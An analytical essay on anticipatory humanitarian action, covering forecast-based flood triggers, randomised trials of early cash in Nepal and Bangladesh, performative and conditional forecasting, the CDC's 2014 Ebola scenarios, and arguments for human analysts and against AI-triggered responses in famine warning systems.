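Lead time limits what an agency can usefully plan to do. The Anticipation Hub's *Forecast-based Financing (FbF) in the Philippines* gives a maximum lead time of three days for a proposed flood protocol, so the plan is to harvest ripe rice, corn and farmed fish early, evacuate livestock and move shopkeepers' stock out of reach of the water. Three days is too short to ship anything from abroad. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (Kilb, Bienstock and Newman, 2026) examines this problem for typhoon relief. Planners who need days to deliver supplies have to send them while the storm's track is still uncertain, and may send them to the wrong place or into the storm's path, while those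 who can deliver within hours can wait for a later, more precise forecast.

The money and paperwork also have to be ready in advance. CERF released its funds within hours in 2020 because the agencies had already completed every approval, according to the Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh*. When the Jamuna threatened to flood again in July 2024, CERF allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes of the flood alert, Yakubu Alhassan reports.

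IFRC's *Cameroon* (2026), the summary of a river flood protocol approved for the Cameroon Red Cross, shows where the money in such a plan goes:

| Use of the money | Swiss francs | When the Red Cross spends it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | 205,762 | Before any trigger |
| Placing supplies in advance | 280,872 | Before any trigger |
| Early action | 463,363 | Once the trigger is reached |
| Total | 949,997 | |

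Slightly more than half of the total pays for readiness, whether or not a flood comes, so a false alarm puts less than half at risk. But donors will still have spent a good deal on a protocol if years pass before a flood.

Designers also need a rule for stopping. In the later Bangladesh rules, described in *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025), the readiness trigger releases money only for preparation, such as warning messages and first supplies. Cash follows only if the national centre forecasts the higher water level and GloFAS shows the flow holding steady or rising for three days. If the flood drops out of the forecasts before then, the agencies stop and lose only the cost of preparing.

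### Warning levels and impact-based warnings

Many warnings work partly like triggers, because each level comes with a response chosen in advance, though nobody is bound to follow it. The IPC scale does this for phases of hunger, and weather services do something similar with colours. Levels also lose information. The British Met Office chooses yellow, amber or red from both the likelihood and the severity of the effects, so a hospital manager who sees only the colour yellow cannot tell whether it means probable minor disruption or a small chance of something dangerous.

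An impact-based warning describes what the hazard will do, and usually what people should do about it. For example, it might tell farmers that water will cover the low fields by Friday and that they should move their cattle tomorrow, because few of them could act on a forecast water level of 20.35 metres at Bahadurabad.

The Philippine Red Cross bases its typhoon trigger on predicted damage to houses. Under the 2019 protocol, which PreventionWeb's *Philippines* (2019) summarises, staff act if a statistical model predicts, 72 hours before landfall, that the wind will totally damage more than 10% of houses in more than three municipalities. The Netherlands Red Cross's data team, 510, built the model. In a later version of the protocol, IFRC describes the team's model as predicting the probability of damage to housing, and lists people in houses made of lightweight materials among those the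 plan is meant to help. A wind that destroys such houses may do little to concrete ones, so predicted damage is a better guide to need than wind speed. But the forecast combines errors in the storm's track with errors in the damage estimate, and a warning that gives the damage without any uncertainty hides both.

### What early cash achieved

Christian and colleagues ran the best test so far of sending aid when a pre-agreed trigger is met. They randomly assigned 138 villages in Nepal and 300 in Bangladesh to receive cash early or later, with the same amount for both groups within each country. Everyone heard the flood warning. In Nepal, where the trigger was met in October 2022, the early group got $115 per household, mostly within two weeks after the flood peak. The later group got it about six weeks after the peak. In Bangladesh in July 2024, the early group got $41 two days before the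 peak, and the later group got it about a month after.

The researchers first surveyed households when only the early group had received its money. In the pooled data from both countries, the small early transfer brought modest gains. It raised the share of households with an acceptable diet by 4.2 percentage points, from about 76%. Food consumption scores were 2.4% higher, though this result fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and families relied less on measures such as skipping meals. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell by 0.10 standard deviations, and life satisfaction rose by 0.18. In Bangladesh, the early group had also borrowed $9 less and saved $3 more.

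The later group caught up once it was paid, and the researchers found almost no differences between the two groups after that. A third group in Bangladesh had to wait two months for its money. Just before that group was paid, the early group was still eating better than it was, so the effect of the early cash hadn't simply worn off. By the last survey all three groups looked alike. Early payment spared people some weeks of hunger and worry without leaving them worse off later, but it didn't visibly improve their later earnings or assets.

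The trial fits poorly with the claim by FAO and WFP that a dollar of early action can save up to seven dollars. However, the trial compared early cash with later cash, while the agencies' figure covers other kinds of aid and the cost of the emergency response. Several of the researchers work for WFP, whose programme they were testing, which makes their plain reporting of the null results more reassuring.

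Pople and colleagues studied the 2020 payments in Bangladesh and found larger effects using a different comparison group. WFP had contracted only one mobile-money company, so households on the aid lists without an active account there got nothing. The researchers compared them with the households that were paid. Recipients were 62% less likely to report having gone a whole day without eating during the flood. Three months later, their children were 5% more likely to have eaten three meals the day before, and the adults reported 18.7% higher life satisfaction. Recipients were also more likely to have evacuated relatives and livestock, and they lost fewer assets. The study was not randomised, and the paid households may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe, such as income. It also compared cash with no cash, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from paying early.

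WFP's callers had not told these households that a flood was coming. Pople and colleagues think the payment itself may have served as a warning. If so, it communicated the forecast without numbers or words.

Neither study tested a false alarm, because a severe flood followed the trigger every time. The randomised trial also did not measure how much aid would go to the wrong people, because the researchers had picked the recipients in both groups beforehand. No one compared a trigger with officials who had the same forecast and approved money but were free to decide. The comparison between 2019 and 2020 on the Jamuna does not separate the effect of the trigger from those of the forecast and the money. Much of the speed may have come from the ready money and the household lists, and an official with both and a probability forecast might have been just as quick.

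### What a badly set trigger costs

A trigger set at the wrong probability leads to the same mistake every season. In the harvest example, a cut-off fixed at 50% cost the official 110 million, compared with 80 million for a cut-off of 20%.

But a poorly chosen trigger can still save more than a good probability forecast if officials are slow to act on the forecast. Suppose that officials who receive the probabilities always choose the right districts but get protection there in time only in some seasons. Each season they are on time saves 70 million compared with never acting. The 50% trigger saves 40 million on average, so officials would have to be on time in more than four seasons out of seven, or 57%, to do better. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends mostly on how often officials are on time, which the flood studies don't report. A trigger at 20% would do better than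 both, but its designers would have to know that 20% was the right threshold.

Designers have chosen quite different trigger numbers. The table gives the earliest trigger in each of four flood plans, which include the newer Bangladesh rule. That rule comes from a WFP presentation, *Anticipatory Action in Bangladesh* (Financial Protection Forum, 2025).

| Plan | Size of flood | Chance required | Notice | Source |
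|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2020 | Once in 5 years | Over 50% | 10 days | Pople and colleagues |
| Bangladesh, 2025 | Once in 10 years | Over 50% | 10 days | Financial Protection Forum |
| Nepal | Once in 2 years | 70% | 7 days | Christian and colleagues |
| Philippines (proposed) | Once in 5 years | Over 70% | Up to 3 days | Anticipation Hub |

Raising the trigger in Bangladesh from a five-year to a ten-year flood may be good policy, since a fund that pays out half as often can pay more each time. But a family facing a once-in-seven-years flood could have counted on the 2020 rule and can't count on the new one. Choosing the trigger is therefore a judgement about whom to help, even though it looks like a technical setting.

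The chosen trigger probabilities are also much higher than the savings agencies claim for early action would imply. If a dollar spent before a flood saves seven when the flood comes, the cost-loss rule favours acting at any probability above one in seven, or about 14%. A 50% trigger implies a saving of only $2 per dollar, and a 70% trigger a saving of $1.43. The designers may doubt the sevenfold saving, and the trial gives them some reason to. They may also be rationing money, since a fund that can afford one large operation every few years will want to save it for the most certain flood, and donors dislike paying to prepare for floods that don't happen.

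Defenders of triggers can fairly point out that anyone can do this sum, because the agencies publish the thresholds. Outsiders can't check an official's private hunch about when to act in the same way. In its framework for super typhoons, OCHA also publishes how often it expects the readiness trigger to be met, once in 5.7 years, so a donor can budget for it. But an outsider can't learn from either figure why the designers chose one probability and rejected a lower one.

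### When the trigger and the need don't match

Aid workers use the insurance term "basis risk" for the mismatch between a trigger and the need it stands for. Money can go out when nobody needs it, fail to go out when people do, or arrive in the wrong place or too late. In late April 2026, WFP and its partners were watching rainfall and river forecasts in north-eastern Bangladesh for a flash flood. On 28 April a bulletin showed that the river at Moulvibazar had already passed its danger level, which meant the crop fields were under water. Everyone had followed the rule, but the national working group did not confirm that the trigger had been reached until that day, after the fields had flooded.

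The 2020 operation was successful, but it also had mismatches. It used one gauge to represent 131 local areas along the river, and satellite images later showed that the flood peaked at very different times in different villages. WFP targeted 40,000 households and reached 38,000 by phone, but paid only 23,434, mainly because it relied on a single mobile-money company. It has since registered 500,000 households in advance.

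Staged triggers are the usual response to basis risk. Suppose that protecting a district costs 2 million, of which 0.4 million is preparation that has to start ten days ahead, and that an unprotected flood costs 10 million. On 100 occasions the ten-day forecast gives a 50% chance of flooding. Five days later the chance has risen to 90% on half of those occasions and fallen to 10% on the other half. An agency with one early trigger protects the district every time and spends 200 million. An agency with two stages spends 40 million preparing every time and 80 million completing the protection on the 50 occasions when the chance rises to 90%. It loses another 50 million to the five floods expected on the other 50, for a total of 170 million. The saving depends on how much the forecast sharpens while there is still time to act.

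OCHA's typhoon framework adds an observational trigger as a backup. If the forecast meets the readiness or action trigger, the agencies start at once. If only the observational trigger is met, someone has to confirm the activation before money is released.

People can also make exceptions to the rule. In October 2022 the forecast for Typhoon Paeng reached the Philippine Red Cross's damage threshold with only 56 hours to go, less than the protocol required. According to IFRC's *Philippines*, an update on the operation, local branches confirmed that they could still act in time, and the Red Cross got an exception. If it had followed the protocol strictly, it would have sent nothing. But each exception restores some of the discretion that the protocol was supposed to remove, and an agency that grants them freely will end up debating every storm.

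Triggers work least well in war. IFRC's *Anticipatory Action for Population Movement* describes an effort to extend the approach to people fleeing their homes. Staff kept raising questions about feasibility, thresholds and how much evidence they would need. In December 2024, planners were still testing their assumptions about trigger models at a workshop in Berlin.

Conflict has no equivalent of the river gauges used to trigger flood aid. The closest substitute is a model's risk score, and at the cut-off that Mueller and Rauh found had the lowest total cost, outbreaks followed only 16% of interventions. A fund that paid out automatically at that level would be early or wrong about five times in six. By their arithmetic it could still be worth the money, but few donors would agree to it in advance. A government that expects a published score to mark it as close to war also has a reason to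 restrict data or put pressure on the forecaster. Triggers may work better for displacement than for the outbreak of war, since people often flee after fighting has started and agencies can prepare along the routes.

### Triggers that an AI system sets off

Existing triggers already rely heavily on computer models, such as GloFAS and the Philippine damage forecast. People still choose the threshold, and they usually confirm that the forecast has met it. The newer proposals would have AI estimate the risk, compare it with the threshold and start the response, or write the instructions that go out.

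*A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) describes one of the more detailed designs. The system adds up weighted scores for the hazard, the people exposed to it, their vulnerability and their behaviour, and tracks the uncertainty of the total. It compares the total with action thresholds set on the basis that a missed disaster is worse than a false alarm. A language model turns the result into separate advice for residents, volunteers and city staff. Software checks the advice against the risk score and a set of rules, labels it with its data sources and uncertainty, and passes it to a human official whenever confidence falls below a preset level. The system also limits how many people one message can reach and gives staff a period in which they can withdraw it.

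Lim's evidence is thin. In a simulation with a generic text alert about flood risk, 42% of participants took the recommended action within 20 minutes. In a study of 52 people, those who got the system's recommendations reported less mental effort than those who got generic alerts (41 versus 59 on a standard questionnaire). Neither result shows that the recommendations were right. City staff in the pilot wanted to know who would be responsible if one was wrong. Lim's answer was to log the time, model version and data behind each recommendation. The log helps investigators after an error, but someone still has to agree in advance to take responsibility.

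A human check that depends on the model's confidence score is weakest when the model is confidently wrong, which can happen when it faces a kind of shock missing from its data. The official who might have caught the error then never sees the case. It would be safer to send some cases to people whatever the score, starting with the most expensive ones. The 16 minutes CERF took in 2024 suggest that approvals done in advance leave time for this, at least for river floods that can be forecast days ahead.

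Retraining a model can change a trigger without the agency agreeing to it. An agency picks a 50% threshold by checking how often the model would have reached it in past seasons and how often a flood followed. If engineers then update the model, either rate may change. The agency would have to repeat the check after each update or freeze the model for the season.

An agency can hardly test a language model on past events. The model's training text probably includes reports of the floods and famines the agency would use, so a good score may come from memory. The agency would have to build a record on new events, and a single river has a once-in-five-years flood only about five times in 25 years. Pooling results from many rivers would shorten the wait, provided the model is about equally good on all of them.

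## The case for forecasting what happens under each response

Forecasts of hunger, epidemics and war are harder to check than forecasts of a river, because the people who respond to them are trying to change what happens. Sending cash to families along the Jamuna doesn't change the height of the water, but if an official sends food to a district with a 60% chance of famine and no famine follows, the food may have prevented it.

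Advocates of conditional forecasts think an official deciding whether to send food aid should get a separate probability for each action she might take. A forecast might give a 60% chance of famine without the aid and 30% with it, which would show her how much difference the aid would make. If she gets only a single figure of 60%, she can't tell whether it already allows for the aid. If it does, the district needs more help than that, and if it doesn't, the aid might be enough. If she then sends the aid and there is no famine, nobody can tell whether the forecast was wrong or the aid worked.

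How much aid would lower a risk can matter more than the size of the risk. Suppose a donor can help only one of two districts. In the first, the chance of famine is 60% without aid and 55% with it, perhaps because fighting blocks the roads. In the second, it is 30% without aid and 5% with it. A donor who ranks districts by risk will choose the first and lower the chance of famine by 5 points, when the same money could have lowered it by 25 points in the second. Funding places in order of risk works only if aid is about equally effective everywhere.

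### Can a published forecast come true?

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would change what people did and so invalidate itself. Forecasts can also bring about what they predict. Merton (1948) named this effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, he illustrated it with an invented bank run, in which customers wrongly believe that a bank is failing and make it fail by withdrawing their money.

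In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that Morgenstern had gone too far. A public forecast, unlike a private one, produces a response, so they asked whether a forecaster could announce a figure that would still be right after people had responded to it. Simon's argument can be drawn on a square, with the announced figure along the bottom, from 0 to 100%, and the resulting risk up the side. If the line showing the risk that results from each announcement runs from the left edge to the right edge without a break, it must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. So a correct public forecast exists whenever the response is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

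Officials' responses do change abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold. Suppose the risk of famine in a district is 60% if nobody acts and 30% if officials send aid, and a trigger has them send it whenever the announced risk is 40% or higher. Announcing 40% or more then lowers the risk to 30%, and announcing anything less leaves it at 60%, so any figure the forecaster announces will be wrong.

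Suppose the risk of a crisis is 60% without aid and 30% with it. If officials send aid whenever the forecast is at least 20%, the forecaster can accurately announce 30%, because they will send aid and the risk will be 30%. If officials are instead more likely to send aid the higher the forecast, so that the risk is 60% minus half the announced figure, the accurate forecast is 40%. Two-thirds of officials respond to that forecast by sending aid, which lowers the average risk to 40%.

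| How officials respond | Single figure that comes true | "60% without aid, 30% with it" |
|---|---|---|
| Act at 40% or more | None | Right |
| Act at 20% or more | 30% | Right |
| More likely to act the higher the figure | 40% | Right |

Only the officials differ between the rows. To give a single figure that comes true, a forecaster has to know how they would react to every number she might announce. The pair of figures, one with aid and one without, is right in all three cases, and she can work it out without knowing anything about the officials. It is also safer to act on. A new minister who sees only the self-consistent forecast of 30% may decide that the district doesn't need its aid, and cancelling the aid would double the risk.

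Economists continued to disagree about how often a forecast can stay correct once published. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that no such forecast may exist even in a well-behaved economy unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one exists in most self-defeating cases. More than one forecast can also be correct. Suppose the chance of fighting in a town is 20% if people stay calm and 60% if they flee or arm themselves, which they do whenever the announced figure is above 50%. Announcing either 20% or 60% would then be correct. Both forecasters would pass a calibration check, although the one who announced 60% had tripled the risk.

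Juan Carlos Perdomo and three colleagues, including Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 and called it performative prediction. Machine learning normally assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the data it learns from. When the data do change, engineers usually retrain the model. In the district where officials act at 40%, retraining never works. A model trained on seasons without aid forecasts a 60% risk, officials act, and famine follows 30% of the time. After retraining, it forecasts 30%, officials stop sending aid, and the risk returns to 60%. With the gradual response, successive versions forecast 60%, 30%, 45%, 37.5% and about 41%, and eventually settle at 40%. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the model's measure of error meets some technical conditions.

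A stable model isn't necessarily the best one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stability to an echo chamber, because the data the model helps produce no longer contradict it. They also point out that a model can reduce its errors either by learning about the world as it is or by steering the world towards a state that is easier to predict. Steering is disturbing in famine forecasting, because the outcome is easy to predict in a district that everyone has stopped trying to help.

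### When a forecast for each action is correct

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, worked out when a forecast for each action stays correct even though decision makers respond to it. In their simplest example, policymakers who expect many Covid-19 cases impose social distancing, which keeps cases low. If they expect few cases, they do nothing and cases soar. No single forecast can be right, but "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the policymakers decide.

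Forecasting what happens under each response works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the response it conditions on, and no hidden factor influences both the response and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that a forecaster who knows only which things influence which can be sure that a correct forecast exists if both conditions hold, but not otherwise.

A published famine forecast may lead officials to send food, but it may also lead traders to hoard grain. Hoarding raises the risk whether or not aid arrives, so publishing a forecast of "a 60% chance of famine without aid" could make the 60% too low. The forecaster would have to condition on the traders' reaction as well as on aid, or keep the forecast private.

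Hidden factors are the more common problem. Suppose half the districts with the forecast "60% without aid, 30% with it" are worse off than the others. Their risk is 80% without aid and 50% with it, while in the better half it is 40% and 10%. Local officials know which districts are worse off and send aid only to those. Famine then occurs in 50% of the districts that got aid and 40% of those that didn't. A model trained on these records would estimate that aid raises the risk of famine by 10 points, when it actually lowers it by 30. A forecaster who knows what the local officials know can give each group its own pair of figures, but without that information, more data of the same kind won't correct the error.

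### Why ordinary scores reward the wrong forecast

The usual ways of scoring forecasters may not encourage them to give a correct conditional forecast, even when one exists. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that can be restated in terms of aid. A stricken district has a 50% chance of recovering within a year if an agency sends cash and a 25% chance if it sends seed, and the agency picks whichever the forecaster rates higher. If she is honest, the agency sends cash, and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she claims that cash has only a 20% chance of working, the agency sends seed, and her expected score improves to 0.19 (lower is better). Her score improves because a 25% chance is easier to forecast than an even one, and her false figure for cash is never tested because the agency doesn't send cash.

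Forecasters in warning systems will often be tempted to exaggerate. Suppose the risk is 30% without action and 10% with it, and acting is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least 40 points. If the forecaster reports these figures honestly, officials do nothing and her expected Brier score is 0.21 (lower is better). If she says the risk without action is 60%, they act, the risk falls to 10%, and her expected score is 0.09. Boeken and colleagues prove that essentially no ordinary score makes honest forecasting her best strategy if her figures can influence the choice of action in any way.

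Single figures can be distorted as well. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied forecasters whose published figure moves the true probability towards it. By Chan's formula, a forecaster who believes the risk is 30%, and whose announcement moves the risk a fifth of the way towards the announced figure, scores best by announcing about 23%. Penalties for forecasters who fail an audit bring the best-scoring figure closer to the honest one, but auditors need some idea of the true probability, and Chan doesn't know how anyone would impose a penalty on an algorithm. A model fitted to past data has no motive to mislead, but if engineers keep whichever version scores best in use, they could unintentionally select for the same distortions.

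Boeken and colleagues offer ways around the impossibility. The simplest is to score the forecaster on how well the official's decision turned out, which gives them both the same goal. But this doesn't penalise a forecaster that predicts 90% without aid and 10% with it when the true figures are 60% and 30%, as long as the official still makes the right choice. Adding a small reward for accuracy about the action taken corrects the forecast for that action, but not for the alternative.

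Another way is to remove the advantage of easy cases. Suppose a forecaster gave a 30% chance of famine to 100 districts that received aid, and famine struck 45 of them. The squared gap between 30% and 45% is 0.0225. The evaluator subtracts the estimated 0.0025 that is due to luck, leaving 0.02. The result measures only how wrong the forecast was, so the forecaster gains nothing by steering officials towards a predictable option. Evaluators can also give more weight to rare choices to make up for their rarity. If officials send aid to 90% of similar districts, each district without aid counts nine times as much as each district with it. The weighting works only if officials sometimes choose each option.

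### The 2014 Ebola scenarios

In September 2014, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues published a well-known conditional forecast of a crisis for the CDC, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*. They estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone would have 550,000 Ebola cases by 20 January 2015 without more intervention or changes in behaviour, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases. If about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other settings that limited transmission by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. In their model, starting to expand treatment in late October instead of late September raised the peak from 1,335 to 4,178 new cases a day, and another month's delay raised it to 10,184.

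In January 2015, when West Africa had recorded about 21,000 Ebola cases, the radio station KAZU (2015) called the CDC's earlier estimate "wildly inflated". Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models* also treated it as a prediction. The CDC explained in its *Questions and Answers* (2015) that its earlier estimates showed what could happen if nothing were done.

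Some of the people involved think this forecast prompted action that kept it from coming true. *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues) reports that the estimates helped persuade the CDC's leaders and US officials to recommend a rapid increase in aid. Ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa* (Chowell, Viboud and colleagues, 2017) describes the dire early estimates as "likely the catalyst" for the strong international response.

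But cases had already begun to fall in some places before that response arrived. In Lofa County, the first part of Liberia that Ebola reached, cases were falling towards the end of August, according to *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes*. The researchers credit much of the fall to a larger treatment centre there, which came before the CDC's report. Across Liberia, aid agencies built most treatment units after cases had begun to decline in September, as *Community trust of government and non-governmental organizations during the 2014-16 Ebola epidemic* recounts. People had also changed how they behaved. In *The Role of Social Mobilization in Controlling Ebola Virus in Lofa County*, modellers fitted the June and July cases without allowing for changes in behaviour, and half of their simulations reached at least 13,411 reported cases in the county by 1 November. When they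 added growing awareness of the disease, the model fitted the actual outbreak.

The CDC's later analysis explains only part of the difference between its Ebola forecast and what happened in Liberia. The forecast was about 23,000 reported cases by 31 October 2014 without further action, and Liberia had 6,525. Washington and Meltzer (2015), in *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers*, estimated that isolating patients in treatment units and community settings had prevented 9,097 cases, which would bring the total without isolation to only about 15,300. The other 7,700 or so cases in the forecast remain unexplained. The estimate also isn't an independent test of the model, because Washington and Meltzer didn't have a count of isolated patients and instead adjusted the share of patients in each setting until the model matched the case numbers. The adjusted shares had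 55% of patients in safer settings while the outbreak was already shrinking, although the 2014 report had called about 70% necessary.

Chowell and colleagues attribute much of the overestimate to the assumption of exponential growth. Ebola spreads mainly within households and at funerals, so local outbreaks slowed after a few rounds of infection. *Inference and Forecast of the Current West African Ebola Outbreak* also used paired scenarios, with weekly "no change" and "improved" forecasts, and for Liberia even the improved forecasts were too high.

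The 2014 report forecast cases with and without action, as advocates of conditional forecasts recommend, and its modellers stated their assumptions. But the forecast without action assumed that donors would build nothing and that Liberians wouldn't change their behaviour. A donor deciding whether to pay for treatment units needed to know how many cases there would be if the units never came but people protected themselves as best they could. That figure was probably much lower than 1.4 million, so the two forecasts overstated how much difference the donor's money would make. The report may still have led to the right decision, because preventing thousands of cases would justify a great deal of spending.

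### Forecasts that might start wars, and accurate ones that do harm

For conflict, the fear is instead that a forecast could help cause the war it predicts, and the evidence is much thinner. *Predictive peacebuilding*, from the Geneva science and diplomacy foundation GESDA, raises the possibility that a prediction of war could make people flee and that their flight could raise the tensions that start one. Good Authority, a political science website, suggests that precautions against a predicted North Korean strike could begin a spiral towards the war they were meant to prevent. Both are plausible conjectures, since armies do react to signs that an enemy is preparing. But governments have many sources of alarm besides a published risk score, so it would be hard to show that the score caused the escalation.

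A medical example shows more clearly how an accurate forecast can hurt people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer patients. The hospital builds a model to predict who will live for six months and treats only those with good prospects. But fast-growing tumours, which give patients the worst prospects, also respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

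In an invented example, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours and 70% of those with slow-growing ones live for six months with treatment, compared with 20% and 65% without it. A model correctly forecasts the 40% and 70% from a hospital's records, and the hospital responds by no longer treating the first group, whose survival halves to 20%. The gap between the groups has widened, so the model now distinguishes them better than before, and an evaluator who looked only at that would call it a success. An aid agency that sent its limited supplies only to districts likely to recover could similarly withhold them from the districts they would help most.

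The same paper shows that if a model is calibrated on past data and is still calibrated after decision makers start using it, either they treat each group as they did before or the changes in treatment made no difference. So if famine still follows 60% of a system's 60% forecasts after officials start acting on them, the officials' response isn't preventing famines. If a system forecasts what would happen without its warnings, useful warnings should make its forecasts match actual outcomes less closely, so calibration can be a misleading way to judge it. The proofs assume two groups of patients and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one. The simulations suggest that harmful models can arise with treatment effects of ordinary size, but they don't show how many hospitals use such models.

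### How to judge a forecast after people have acted on it

The easiest way to limit the effect of responses on a forecast is to forecast only a short way ahead. In work that Boeken and colleagues cite, Covid-19 forecasters kept to horizons so brief that new health measures would hardly affect the result. Chowell and colleagues think that any forecast of an emerging epidemic beyond a few weeks should count as a scenario. However, short-term accuracy can mislead. The CDC's Ebola model was within 9% of reported cases in both countries about two weeks after the last data it used, but this was weak evidence of how accurate it would be over four months. A donor who needs eight months' notice also can't use a two-week forecast.

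Forecasters can instead predict the hazard and leave out the harm. Aid changes how many people go hungry after a drought but not how much rain falls, so anyone can check a rainfall forecast against the rain. In their review of the field, *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) note that feedback loops are less common in weather prediction than in areas such as medicine. Someone still has to estimate what the drought will do to people, and that estimate can't be checked the same way because aid changes the outcome. Forecasters can't separate hazard from harm like this in epidemics and wars, because human behaviour is part of the hazard.

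To score forecasts for each response, evaluators usually have to know what people did. An agency that publishes "60% without aid, 30% with it" should also record who sent what, where and when. Evaluators then score the 30% if aid came and the 60% if it didn't. If half the planned aid came, neither figure applies, which is a reason to publish a figure for partial aid too. Washington and Meltzer lacked such a record, so they had to infer how many Ebola patients were in safer settings. Agencies should record actions as they happen, because anyone who writes them down after the outcome is known will be tempted to remember a stronger response to the crises that didn't happen.

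Assigning aid at random removes the hidden factors that decide where it goes, which records alone can't do. For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that give the model to some caregivers at random and not to others. An aid agency that can't reach every district at once could draw lots for which to help first, much as the flood researchers in Nepal and Bangladesh did with cash. The other districts show what happens without aid until it reaches them. Few people would accept a lottery if the agency had enough supplies for everyone and the risk was high.

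Sample size also limits the use of trials. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 42 districts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in risk from 60% to 30%, and more if neighbouring districts share the same weather. Effects on war are much harder to detect. If intervention prevents one outbreak in four, it might lower a country's risk of war in a given month from 4% to 3%, and detecting that would take about 5,300 cases in each group. At 25 interventions a month, roughly the number in Mueller and Rauh's best policy, the trial would last more than 17 years.

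### Causal guesses and convenient branches

Some statisticians object that each conditional forecast makes a causal claim that most crisis data can't support. A forecaster may know how often famine follows drought without knowing how much 10,000 tonnes of grain would change the risk. Advocates reply that a single figure depends on the same guesses but leaves them unstated. If the risk is 60% without aid and 30% with it, a forecaster who publishes 45% has assumed that aid halves the risk and that officials have an even chance of sending it. A model trained on past outcomes has past aid patterns built into its forecasts, so it will tend to understate the danger after cuts like those of 2022 to 2025, when funding for the five worst hunger hotspots fell by more than half.

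This reply is convincing about what a single figure hides, but forecasters often don't know how well a response would work. An honest forecaster will often have to give a wide range for the risk if action is taken, such as "60% without aid, 20 to 50% with it". That can still be enough to decide. If the aid costs a tenth of what the famine would cost, cutting the risk by 10 percentage points pays for it, and even a 50% risk with aid would be a cut that large. For war, where nobody has good estimates of how well interventions work, the range may be too wide to help, and forecasters should say so.

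Readers may also mistake one scenario for the forecast. Officials may like scenarios, but the 2014 Ebola report gave both cases in its opening summary, and the public remembered 1.4 million. In their later review, Meltzer and colleagues describe how hard it was to explain assumptions to people unfamiliar with models, some of whom might treat a dispute over one assumption as a reason to dismiss everything. So printing both figures in the same document isn't enough. A forecaster can make them harder to quote separately by giving both for the same date in one sentence and leading with the difference. "Each month of delay triples the peak" is harder to mistake for a prediction than "1.4 million cases".

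The last objection is that whoever chooses the scenarios can choose them to frighten people. Unfolding Atlas' *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, a blog post in favour of conditional forecasts, suggests that climate scientists worry that allowing for society's response would calm the fears that drive that response. Chowell and colleagues write that the early Ebola estimates had "an important role for advocacy". If officials come to believe that forecasters pick the "no action" case to alarm people, they will discount it the next time, even when it is accurate.

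Forecasters can guard against this by agreeing on the branches with officials before the season starts, as designers do with triggers. One branch should always cover the response that donors have already paid for, because that response is the most likely to occur and evaluators can therefore score its branch most often. They will rarely be able to check the no-response branch against an outcome. Forecasters who publish that branch should at least say whether it assumes that the people in danger will do nothing to protect themselves.

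## The case for keeping human analysts between the model and the decision

Someone has to decide what a forecast assumes about the people in danger, write the assumption down, and defend it when an official asks. Many people who run famine warning systems think a human analyst should do this. They want AI to give analysts better data and faster tools, but they want an analyst to judge each forecast and take responsibility for it before it reaches an official.

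Button, writing for FEWS NET in June 2026, and Anderson and colleagues, in a commentary in *Nature Food* that August, argue for keeping human analysts between the model and the decision. Neither opposes AI, and the commentary recommends using more of it wherever structured data are plentiful, as in satellite imagery and in climate and crop forecasting. It objects to models that predict hunger directly, because many of the places at risk have short and patchy records and the causes of hunger there keep changing, so a model may have to make predictions about conditions its training data don't cover. Weston Anderson, the lead author, told the University of Maryland that repeated aid cuts have put "tremendous pressure" on warning systems to save money with AI.

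Two of the commentary's fifteen authors, Dave English and Tim Hoffine, are on FEWS NET's staff, so they are defending their own work. But another, Paola Vesco, co-authored the VIEWS forecasting challenge, so at least one person who works on models also signed it.

### How FEWS NET builds a forecast

FEWS NET issues a full outlook in February, June and October and updates it in the months between. *How We Make Projections* lists the eight steps its analysts follow for each outlook. For an invented herding district in the Horn of Africa, they would set the area and the period, then classify current conditions, say as Phase 3. Next they would write down their assumptions, such as that the October rains will be poor, maize prices will rise by a fifth, and aid will continue at its present level. FEWS NET's glossary defines an assumption as a judgement about the type, size and timing of a future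 event, so "prices may rise" would be too vague. The analysts would then work out how these assumptions affect households' income, and then their food. In this case, herders would sell thinner animals for less money and get less milk. The analysts would use this to project how households will fare, and then the phase of the whole area. Last, they would list events that could change the result, such as a complete failure of the rains.

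FEWS NET analysts produce one "most likely" scenario and don't attach a probability to it. That scenario can still be unlikely. If it depends on five independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being right, all five will hold only about a third of the time.

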